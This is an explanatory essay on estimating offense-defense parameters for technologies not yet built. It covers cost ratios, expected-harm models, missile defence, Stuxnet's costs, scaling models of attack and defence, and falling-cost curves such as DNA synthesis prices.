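# Estimating offense-defense parameters for technologies not yet built

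## What is being estimated, and why before the technology exists?

The offense-defense balance compares how easy it is to attack successfully with how easy it is to prevent or absorb an attack. Scholars in military studies first used the idea to ask how hard it was for one state to conquer another, and writers on cybersecurity, biological weapons and artificial intelligence have since borrowed it. Estimating offense-defense parameters means estimating what attack and defense cost, how often an attack works, how much harm it can do, and how many people would try. These quantities are difficult to estimate even for weapons with a long record of use, and harder for a technology that nobody has built. But governments and developers often need the estimates most before the technology exists.

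Offense-defense parameters are estimated before the technology exists because laws, safeguards and physical defences take years to put in place, while data on attacks arrive only after the harm. This is an instance of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after the historian of science David Collingridge, who is quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, explains that a technology's effects are hard to see before it is used at scale, and that by the time they are visible, people with a stake in the technology resist controls. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety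 Report 2026*, describe much the same problem for AI policy as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

For many technologies, it has been tolerable to wait for harm to appear before dealing with it. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts as a rough success, provided that nature is forgiving enough not to collapse in the meantime. But exhaust fumes do their harm gradually and measurably, while a single catastrophic attack may give no such warning. The usual way to make a technology safe is to deploy an early version, see what goes wrong and fix it. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* points out that this won't work for the most dangerous biotechnologies and AI systems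 if the first failure is a catastrophe. Testing before release helps, but only to a degree. Participants in an expert discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly complained that tests of frontier AI models lag behind what the models can do.

### Four quantities in place of one balance

People use the phrase "offense-defense balance" loosely. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, take it to mean the relative ease of attack and defence, and add that any such balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* uses invented countries to show how the balance between the same two armies can differ by objective. An invader must outspend a mountainous neighbour three to one to seize half its territory, but could seize all of it by matching the neighbour's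 spending, because a small population cannot cover the whole country.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found writers using the term for the extent of damage, for vulnerability, for difficulty and for the propensity to attack, and concluded that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. Splitting the balance into separate quantities avoids most of the muddle. Four of them matter here:

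- The cost ratio is what a defender must spend to offset an attack, divided by what the attacker spends on it. If an attack costing $1 million forces $5 million of defence, the ratio is 5. Anything above 1 favours the attacker.
- The success probability is the chance that one attempt achieves the attacker's aim against the defences in place.
- The damage ceiling is the largest harm that a single successful attack could cause.
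- The actor count is the number of people or groups both able and willing to attempt an attack in a given period.

Some of the literature inverts the cost ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* divides the attacker's cost by the defender's, so larger numbers favour defence.

A new technology can change one of these quantities without changing the others. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes diffusion risk, where a dangerous capability reaches more people, from amplification risk, where specialised tools raise the limit of what already sophisticated actors can do. Diffusion raises the actor count and amplification raises the damage ceiling, and the two call for different policies. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a technology's offensive or defensive potential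 depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. An estimate therefore means very little unless it gives a date and states which defences it assumes.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also doubts whether it is useful to work out which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That objection is fair for the direction of policy, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend or which threats to spend it on, and a verdict of "offense-dominant" is too coarse for those decisions.

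### From the parameters to expected harm

The standard way to combine such quantities is to multiply them:

expected annual harm = capable and willing actors × attempts per actor per year × success probability × average harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors. It separates the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI may lead more people to attack and may also let each of them attack more often. An older version from counter-terrorism has three terms: threat, vulnerability and consequence. Vulnerability is the probability that protection fails once an attack has begun.

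These invented numbers illustrate the formula. Suppose 2,000 people have the skill and money to carry out some attack, and each year 1 in 1,000 of them tries once. The actor count is then 2, and there are two attempts a year. If 5% of attempts succeed, there are on average 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. If each success causes $10 billion in harm, expected annual harm is $1 billion.

An expected loss of $1 billion a year can mean no harm in about nine years out of ten and a $10 billion disaster in the other. If attempts are independent, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 37%. If the true rate were half as high, it would be about 61%. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore barely help anyone tell a $1 billion problem from a $500 million one, which is another reason why waiting for attack data is a poor plan, even when the waiting does no harm.

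The formula uses average harm, which is different from the damage ceiling. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost about $5 billion each and the other costs $500 billion. The average is still roughly $10 billion, but half of the expected harm comes from an event that would occur about once in a thousand years. An analyst who looked only at typical attacks would miss that half. The ceiling matters because it limits how much rare attacks can raise the average.

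The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined a US department that was already using the three-term version of this product. The committee judged the framework sound for breaking risk into parts and organising information. But it found that, outside natural disasters, none of the department's methods was yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. It still saw value in careful, well-documented estimates that state their uncertainty, even when historical data are scarce. Murray and colleagues also seem right that forecasters can learn from numerical forecasts, because a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage can turn out plainly wrong, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is very hard to refute.

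Some analysts score technologies instead of multiplying probabilities. Marina Favaro, writing for the Modern War Institute, asked ten experts to rate space and cyber technologies using a method from the research organisation RAND. She then added up five ratings for each technology, including maturity, gain in capability and ease of countering. AI-trained cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles ranked among the top five. Such a ranking can help analysts decide what to study first, but not whether a $300 million defence is worth buying, because the total score has no unit.

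The cost ratio affects expected harm indirectly, by changing the factors in the product. If an attack gets cheaper, more people can afford it. Suppose the 2,000 capable people in the example become 6,000, so that expected harm triples from $1 billion to $3 billion a year. Defenders respond by spending an extra $500 million a year, which cuts the success probability from 5% to 1%. Expected harm falls to $600 million, less than the original $1 billion, but society is still worse off because harm and new defence spending together come to $1.1 billion. The cost ratio helps determine how much extra defenders must spend, and the formula does not include that spending.

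Arms spending can account for more of the damage than fighting does. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states fare worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because deterring an attack then takes very heavy arms spending. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely in the model, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper.

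The ratio also changes as the two sides spend. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models AI in cybersecurity and compares what one more unit of investment buys the attacker with what it buys the defender. In the model, attackers can degrade the defender's AI tools. Deploying more tools gives attackers more to degrade, so a defender who starts with the advantage can lose it by spending more. The paper calls its ratio a "local diagnostic", meaning that it describes relative effectiveness at one point. Outcomes depend on costs and on how each side responds.

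### How far from built?

"Not yet built" covers very different situations, the nearest of which is an existing technology becoming cheaper or more plentiful. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between quantitative change, such as Britain and Germany racing to build more dreadnoughts, and qualitative change, such as the arrival of the first dreadnought. They expect quantitative change to be much easier to forecast. New forms of force call for new tactics, which attackers and defenders find partly by trial and error in combat. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire, which already existed, had tilted the balance towards defence. The line between the two kinds of change can blur. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat larger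 drone swarms as mainly a quantitative change, but a swarm of billions, which they mention as a possibility, might well call for tactics that nobody has tried.

New combinations of parts that people have already demonstrated separately are further off. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studies one such case, a lone attacker who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic with help from AI. Such an attack has no precedent, but it breaks into steps, and several of the steps have been covered by case studies or tests. Estimation is also easier when the mechanism of harm is familiar. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology can be new while its risks are well understood, because innovation changes neither the chemical elements nor the physical and biological processes through which they do damage. According to the article, a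 newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble for regulators better than a new technology does.

The technologies furthest from being built are those that science permits but nobody has demonstrated even in part. The closest cases in *Social Control of Technological Risks* concern accidents, not attacks. One is early recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, and the other is the later fear that collisions in particle accelerators might set off a runaway process that destroyed the Earth. Experts disagreed over whether these dangers deserved serious attention, and some thought the accelerator disaster impossible. Analogies with better-known processes gave only very weak upper limits on its probability.

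The direct evidence thins out accordingly:

| | Cost ratio | Success probability | Damage ceiling | Actor count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More or cheaper versions of an existing technology | Prices and budgets on both sides | Past attempts, at today's scale and against today's defences | Damage from past attacks, which is a minimum for the ceiling | Known users and past attackers |
| New combination of demonstrated parts | Prices of the parts, but not of assembling them or of defending against the whole | Tests of single steps | Measured effects of the harmful part, if its mechanism is familiar | Counts of people with the skills, but not of those who would try |
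| Known only to be physically possible | None | None | Physical limits, such as available energy or the number of people exposed | None |

Willingness to attack is the hardest parameter to estimate, even for a weapon that already exists. We can learn little from a record of past attackers about people who would attack only if the weapon were cheaper.

### Baseline, uplift, reference class and interval

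A handful of statistical terms recur in this field, and Righetti's study can illustrate most of them.

The baseline is the level of risk or performance without the new technology. Righetti puts the baseline chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15% a year. If AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability, his estimate rises to 1.0% a year. The difference, 0.85 percentage points, is what Murray and colleagues call marginal risk. A decision about the new technology can affect only this part of the risk.

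Uplift is the improvement a tool gives its user over the best alternative already available, such as an ordinary internet search. Righetti's scenario assumes that the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza rises from about 1% to about 11%, though nobody has measured this. The same uplift can be reported as ten percentage points or as elevenfold, so readers need to know which measure a study uses. The risk of an epidemic rises by less, roughly sevenfold, because the other people and steps in the model change less.

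A reference class is a set of past cases that an estimator treats as similar enough to supply a starting figure. The choice is easy for a flood because hydrologists have the river's own gauge records and can infer older floods from traces in the landscape. The National Research Council calls the analysis of natural hazards reasonably mature because it rests on historical data and physical models. A kind of attack that has never happened has no record, so the estimator has to use the record of other kinds of attack. A drone attack by one person, for example, could be grouped with bombings by individuals or with assassinations. The two classes may give quite different rates, and the estimator cannot tell from the data which class is right.

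A 90% interval is a range that the estimator gives a 90% chance of containing the true value. Righetti's interval for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a seventyfold range. With the AI thresholds crossed, it runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Much of the uncertainty is common to both figures. For instance, if a released virus is more likely to take off than he thinks, both figures go up together. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't imply that AI might make no difference in his model. Both intervals cover only his uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the model left something out.

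### Forecasts that prompt a defence

Forecasts of attacks can change the attacks, because defenders read them. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* considers small, cheap drones that carry bombs and might assassinate world leaders. It predicts more spending on counter-drones and bulletproof glass but no rise in deaths, because losing a leader is so harmful that a protective service will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the loss. It concludes that the usual extrapolations, such as a prediction of more assassinations, are upper bounds on how much worse off a new offensive technology can make its victims.

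That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. It holds only if a defence exists, costs less than the harm, arrives before the attack, and has somebody to pay for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that theoretical results in favour of cyber defence assume that companies will invest in it, and focuses on the organisations that lag behind. Reactions to a forecast can also increase the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that drivers of more efficient cars drive more, which can undo up to a third of the fuel saved. A reassuring forecast might likewise persuade defenders to relax, and an alarming one might give somebody the idea for an attack.

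This makes forecasts hard to grade. In the earlier example with $1 billion of expected harm a year, if the forecast persuades defenders to cut the success probability from 5% to 1%, expected harm falls to $200 million. Someone checking the forecast later would find it five times too high, although it may have been exactly right about what would have happened had defenders not responded. Murray and colleagues suggest comparing predicted damage with real year-on-year losses, which works only if someone has also recorded what defenders did in between. The remedy is to make the forecast conditional, as with Righetti's figures for AI-assisted attacks, which hold "absent further mitigations". A second figure, for harm after the response the forecaster expects, could be checked fairly against events.

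## Can the costs of attack and defence be compared before either is built?

Analysts can compare the costs of attack and defence before anyone builds either, and governments have argued over weapons programmes on that basis. The comparison also requires an estimate of how well the defence will work, which is usually a bigger problem than estimating prices. An error in that estimate can turn a ratio that favours the defender into one that favours the attacker.

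### What goes into the ratio

In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This is the inverse of the cost ratio. If a country has $1 billion of forces on its border and an invader needs $3 billion of forces to break in, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is 3 and the cost ratio is one-third.

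Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible, so that the cost ratio does not also measure the skill of the generals. This is a strong assumption for a weapon nobody has used, because nobody yet knows the best way to use it or defend against it.

The definition also needs a stated goal, in this case taking territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that an analyst could score even that by area, by economic value or by a simple yes or no. Someone attacking a power grid might want an hour's blackout or a month's, and the two would cost very different amounts.

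Garfinkel and Dafoe also object to the idea that an attacker who spends enough is certain to succeed. They start from a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after spending A against a defender who has spent D. Their version of the ratio is

R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S)

where S is the level of success the attacker wants. Suppose a defender has spent $50 million, and an attack with an even chance of working costs $20 million. The ratio is 2.5. If an attacker who wants a 90% chance must spend $60 million, the ratio is about 0.8. The same defence looks weak against a gambler and strong against someone who needs to be sure.

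R also varies with D, the amount the defender has already spent. If attackers always needed three dollars for every defender's dollar, $3 million would be just enough to beat $1 million, and $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe see no general reason to expect the ratio to stay constant in this way. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to compare the total cost of each side's forces or the cost of the next addition to them, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

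### Missile defence

Missile defence is the main case in which governments argued over a cost ratio before deciding what to build. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, argued that if the United States built a heavy shield against Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. The argument returned after 1983, when President Ronald Reagan proposed a far more ambitious shield, partly in space. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze said the shield had to be able to survive an attack on itself and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that extra defence had to be cheap enough that the Soviet Union would have no reason to add missiles.

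Nobody could apply Nitze's test with much confidence, because the weapons did not exist. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that it would take a decade or more of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. The following year the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, warned that the shield's software might fail catastrophically the first time it was needed in a war. Both findings concerned performance, and without an estimate of how well the defence would perform, prices are little help in comparing its cost with the cost of attack.

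The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's can depend heavily on how well the defence performs. In an invented example, an attacker builds a missile for $10 million and adds five decoys at $0.5 million each, for a total of $12.5 million. Each interceptor costs the defender $4 million and, for simplicity, never misses. If the defender cannot tell the warhead from the decoys, it must shoot at all six objects, which costs $24 million and gives a ratio of 24/12.5, or about 1.9. If it can, it needs only one interceptor, and the ratio is 4/12.5, or about 0.3.

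Errors in price matter much less in this example. A defender who must shoot at everything would need interceptors at about $2.1 million, roughly half the assumed price, to bring the ratio down to 1. If the defender can spot the warhead, the ratio favours the attacker only when interceptors cost more than $12.5 million, three times the assumed price. With a mediocre sensor, the ratio is close to 1 and could fall on either side. It is 0.96 if the sensor rules out three of the five decoys and 1.28 if it rules out only two. An analyst could defend either figure before anyone has built the sensor or seen the decoys.

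The problem is more acute under Nitze's test, which applies only to the next purchase. An attacker whose decoys work can add a sixth decoy for $0.5 million and force the defender to buy another $4 million interceptor. The marginal ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is therefore 8, about four times the ratio for the whole missile.

A sensor that reliably spots the warhead would make extra decoys worthless. Suppose it costs $10 billion to develop and the attacker has 1,000 missiles. Development then adds $10 million to the cost of stopping each missile, which raises the defence-to-attack cost ratio from 0.3 to 1.1. A government deciding whether to develop the sensor should use the higher figure. Once it has spent the $10 billion, the lower figure is the better guide to whether the attacker can gain by building more missiles.

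Published price estimates for Golden Dome, the US missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in 2025, differ widely, largely because the estimators assume different shields. Even if they agreed on the price, calculating the ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's would also require an estimate of what the attacker would spend to get past the shield. And a ratio above 1 would not by itself make the shield a bad purchase. A rich country might sensibly pay $24 million to stop a $12.5 million missile from reaching a city, and would be in trouble only if the attacker could afford to keep adding missiles.

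### What Stuxnet cost

It is hard to estimate the cost of an attack even after it has happened. The United States and Israel designed Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment facilities and came to light in 2010. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, used Stuxnet to test the common belief that cyberspace favours the attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* found that scholars lean towards that belief but have not reached a consensus.

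Slayton concluded that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she calls these figures "retrospective order-of-magnitude estimates". Read literally, they allow a ratio of defence to attack spending anywhere between 0.01 and 1. The evidence favours the defender, but the size of the advantage is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, even for a single well-publicised attack that outside experts had studied for years.

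The cost ratio also requires the amount Iran would have had to spend to stop Stuxnet, which differs from what it did spend, since the worm got in. Analysts can reverse the result by counting costs differently. In at least one other model, Stuxnet cost the defender seven times as much as the attacker. Scholars have cited the attack as proof both that cyberattacks are easy and that they are hard.

Slayton's explanation of what the money was spent on is more useful for forecasting than her totals. According to her policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), skilled labour cost both sides more than technology did. The attackers spent heavily on intelligence. To sabotage centrifuges covertly, they had to know the methods and settings that Iranian engineers used to control pressure. Much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant is tacit, practical skill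 that engineers pass on to each other without writing it down. Hackers cannot steal that from a computer, so the attackers needed spies on the ground, which is expensive and risky. A tool that made hacking much cheaper would therefore have reduced only part of the attackers' costs.

Breaking into an ordinary office network is much cheaper, and the attacker has a statistical advantage there. A large system contains many flaws, and the defender is unlikely to fix them all before an attacker finds one to use. The size of this advantage depends on the defending organisation. A software company can check for common errors before it releases a product. A competent user scans its own systems, to which it has full access, and installs updates promptly. Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defence so far to poor management.

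The cost ratio of the same attack can therefore differ greatly between a well-run bank and a badly run hospital. Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides perform at their best, whereas Slayton treats the difference in their skill as one of the main causes of the balance. Slayton's approach is better for predicting losses, because real defenders are often far from their best. But it requires forecasters to predict how competent particular organisations will be, as well as what the technology will do.

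Slayton also argues that costs are not very informative without benefits. She estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on the attack or the defence. Stuxnet set the programme back by less than three months. If a year's delay was worth $10 billion to the attackers, this delay was worth up to $2.5 billion, still more than they spent. This crude calculation ignores Slayton's point that the attack probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium, but it suggests that a cost ratio well below 1 may not deter an attacker who badly wants the result.

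In a review for ISSF, an online forum on international security scholarship, Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl without assuming they are typical, and that many states want to carry out attacks like Stuxnet. Both points are fair, because one case is enough to refute the claim that attack is always cheaper in cyberspace, but not to establish a typical cost ratio for predicting the next attack.

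Valeriano was more hopeful about getting probabilities from public breaches and war games. Slayton doubts it because successful intruders rarely reveal their wasted work, which is part of what an intrusion costs. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's cyber defence exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. He said that the organisers did not count, because recording each attempt would distract the people making it, and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data.

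### What happens when both sides spend more

A new technology often lets both attackers and defenders do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe show with simple models that these two increases may not cancel out. In two of their cases, a ground invasion and a search for software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The software model counts "zero days", flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws in the system, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender find. The two sides search independently, so each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being unknown to the defender. As long as neither side has found everything,

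expected zero days = A × (N − D)/N

The table is for a system with 100 flaws, assuming that finding a flaw costs both sides the same. It shows how many flaws the attacker gets if it searches as hard as the defender, and then the cost ratio for an attacker who wants nine zero days.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many flaws | Flaws the attacker must find to expect nine zero days | Cost ratio |
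|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 9 | 90 | 1.0 |

Once the defender finds more than 91 of the flaws, the attacker cannot expect nine zero days however much it spends. The technology is the same in every row and only the amount of searching changes, yet the ratio nearly triples and then falls back. An analyst who measured a ratio of 1 in the first row and assumed it would stay there would be badly wrong about the second.

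The invasion model works in a similar way. A border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's local strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. With one division on each side, the attacker sends its whole division to a point held by a tenth of a division, loses a fifth of its strength and gets 0.8 of a division through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through. With four each, only 0.8 gets through, and with five each, nothing does. As both sides grow, the attacker at first benefits from having more troops to send through weakly held points, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold every point.

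This model of war is very simplified, with no reinforcements and no difference between crossing points. But Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing the assumptions leaves the basic mechanism intact, and that a much more complex model from 1991, with several dozen parameters, has the same pattern. They illustrate the mechanism with the 1944 Normandy landings. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops over many possible sites. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans might have been able to hold every site comfortably.

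Missiles are probably an exception. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a standard model in which the defender shares its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the target. Suppose Q is 1 and P is 80%. If ten missiles meet 20 interceptors, each missile has a 4% chance of getting through, so the defender can expect 0.4 hits. If both sides double, to 20 missiles and 40 interceptors, the expected number of hits also doubles, to 0.8.

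To hold the damage at 0.4 hits against 20 missiles, the defender needs 53 interceptors, because it must now assign three interceptors each to most of the missiles. With missiles at $10 million and interceptors at $4 million, stopping the first ten missiles costs the defender $80 million against the attacker's $100 million, a ratio of 0.8. Stopping the next ten costs another $132 million, a ratio of 1.3. The defence is cheaper than the attack at ten missiles but fails Nitze's test before the attacker reaches 20. The model allows only one round of firing, and a defender with time to fire, check the results and fire again would need fewer interceptors.

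Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could in practice use enough interceptors to form a wall that no missile could pass, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think a wall of defensive drones is more plausible, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they call that outcome "far from certain".

The models partly support Garfinkel and Dafoe's claim that changes in quantity are easier to foresee than new kinds of force. If an analyst knows that defenders can eventually cover every gap, the analyst can use the models to predict that attackers will gain first and defenders later, but not when defenders will start to gain. In the software model, this happens when the defender has found half of the flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search.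 If they do, defenders' gains could be postponed indefinitely. Better search tools may help defenders sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

### Adaptation

A defender can also buy a different kind of defence instead of more of the same, as in the earlier case of drones and bulletproof glass. A naive ratio of damage to attack cost therefore gives only an upper bound on the defender's losses. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a ratio of a million to one. If the navy could neutralise the drones for $50 million, it would do so and lose only that amount.

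But the upper bound holds only if the defender has to adapt only once. If the attacker can get round each new defence with a $1 million redesign, the navy must spend another $50 million every time. Each payment is worth making because it protects a $10 billion ship, but after 200 rounds the navy has spent the price of the ship. The relevant cost ratio here is 50, the price of each new defence divided by the price of defeating the last one. Estimating it requires guessing the cost of defences and redesigns that nobody has thought of yet.

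A forecaster needs to estimate how long a defence takes to install as well as its price. Suppose the $50 million defence works permanently but takes five years to install, and the carrier has a 5% chance of being lost in each of those years. The expected loss during the wait is about $2.3 billion, some 45 times the price of the defence. If installation took six months, the expected loss would be about $250 million. Both figures are below the $10 billion bound, so the bound is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a slow defender from a fast one.

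Large physical defences are slow to change. France's Maginot Line, a string of forts along part of its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, and historical accounts suggest that cost was a significant reason. France could have extended the line and had a great deal to lose, but it had not done so by 1940, when Germany attacked through the gap.

Software should be quicker, since a company can send out a fix in hours. Garfinkel and Dafoe go further in their model and treat a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but someone still has to write the fix and every user has to install it. Slayton's finding that most cyber defence fails through poor management suggests that many organisations are slow to adopt defences that already exist and cost little. For them, the naive ratio may be more accurate than the adaptation argument implies, at least for the first few years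 after an attack becomes possible.

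## What do falling-cost curves say about when an attack becomes affordable?

An attack can be possible for years before anyone who wants to try it can afford it. To estimate how long this gap will last, analysts usually take the price of something the attack needs, such as computing or synthetic DNA, and extend its past decline into the future. This gives a usable estimate of when the input will be cheap, although the error is larger than most charts show. The estimate is much less reliable for when the attack itself will be cheap, because purchased inputs can be a small part of its total cost.

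### Moore's rule and Wright's rule

Moore's rule generalises a forecast about transistors by Gordon Moore of Intel. It assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−gt)

C(0) is today's cost, t is the number of years from now, and g is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. If g is 0.25, cost falls by about 22% a year, and a capability that costs $1 million today will cost $100,000 in about 9.2 years.

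Wright's rule, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, ties cost to experience instead of time:

C(N) = C(1) × N^(−w)

N is the number of units ever made. Each doubling of N multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Cost then falls to a tenth of its original level after a little over ten doublings, however long those take. If people have made only ten units so far, that means about 13,000 units. A device that became popular with farmers or hobbyists could reach that number quickly.

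If cumulative production grows exponentially at a steady rate r, then g = w × r and the two rules give the same forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both rules on 51 products and found that they perform about equally well, because production of most products grows fairly smoothly. Their tests of Wright's rule used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

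Wright's rule is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government subsidised a technology or restricted its sale, but only if increased production drives the cost down. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that falling costs may instead drive production up, since people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper.

### How wrong the forecasts are

Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran the best test of Moore's rule in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from various past years, fitting the trend to the five yearly changes before each starting year. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

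Their simplest error model is

variance of the error in log cost = K² × (t + t²/m)

K is the typical size of the random yearly departures from the trend, and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit it. The t term accounts for random shocks, which accumulate over time. The t²/m term accounts for possible error in the estimated trend, which would have little effect on a forecast for next year but a large effect on one for twenty years from now.

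For the $1 million capability, suppose that K is 0.2 and m is 15. After 9.2 years the variance is 0.04 × (9.2 + 5.6), or about 0.59, so the standard deviation of log cost is about 0.77. The central forecast is $100,000, with a 95% range of about $22,000 to $450,000.

Even that range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grew over time much as the formula predicts, but that squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good or bad years tend to be followed by similar ones. Their corrected formula widens the range to roughly $13,000 to $750,000. At the top of that range, the price falls by only a quarter in nine years.

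Under the same formula, the chance that the capability costs less than $100,000 is about 6% after five years and about 84% after fifteen. A government that needs five years to install a defence could probably wait a little before starting, but one that needs ten years is already late on the central forecast.

The noise of 0.2 is invented but realistic. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also less predictable, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a K of about 0.21 for a technology improving at this rate. DNA sequencing (reading DNA) improved fastest, with g at 0.84 and K at 0.83. In an ordinary year, its cost might have done anything from staying the same to falling by 80%.

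My main reservation about applying these results to attacks is that a forecaster might forget the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out.

Dropping 13 technologies made sense in a study of improving technologies, but nobody can tell in advance whether a new technology will improve. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The method also needs a price record, which an unbuilt weapon does not have, so analysts use the prices of its inputs instead.

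### DNA synthesis

Synthetic DNA has one of the longer price records in biology. Robert Carlson began collecting prices in 2000, largely by phoning people in the industry, and the charts became known as Carlson curves. The table gives some of the prices per base (a single chemical letter of DNA) from *DNA synthesis cost data* (Carlson, 2022).

| Year | Reading DNA | Short strands | Whole genes |
|---|---|---|---|
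| 2003 | $0.05 | $0.15 | $4.00 |
| 2006 | $0.00075 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 2009 | $0.000008 | $0.08 | $0.39 |
| 2012 | $0.0000016 | $0.06 | $0.20 |
| 2014 | $0.0000016 | $0.06 | $0.15 |

Between 2003 and 2012, the cost of sequencing DNA fell about 30,000-fold, while the cost of synthesizing genes fell 20-fold and that of short DNA strands only 2.5-fold. Anyone who used the sequencing curve to forecast synthesis costs would have overestimated the decline by a factor of more than 1,000.

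The curves then flattened, and Carlson wrote in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014), a post on his blog synthesis.cc, that prices "have stopped falling precipitously". By about 2016, in *On DNA and Transistors*, he estimated that gene prices were falling only about 5% a year, compared with an average of 26% a year between 2003 and 2014 in his own table. The table also shows genes dropping to 2 cents a base by 2017, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% annual decline and is well below what suppliers advertise today. Part of the discrepancy may arise because some suppliers have sold DNA below cost, and because some prices may count both strands of the molecule while others count one.

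List prices from a single supplier are easier to compare. Twist Bioscience's 2020 prospectus, reproduced in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*, gives standard prices of 7 cents a base pair for basic genes and 9 cents for sequence-perfect ones. Twist Bioscience's *Gene Synthesis* page still lists the same entry prices, with prices up to 23 cents for long and difficult sequences. Its rival IDT also started at 7 cents in 2025. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* reports a median entry price of 11 cents among four suppliers in August 2026. For short strands, Eurofins Genomics charges 23 or 44 cents a base at a common order size, depending on the packaging, and as little as 10 cents for the smallest amounts.

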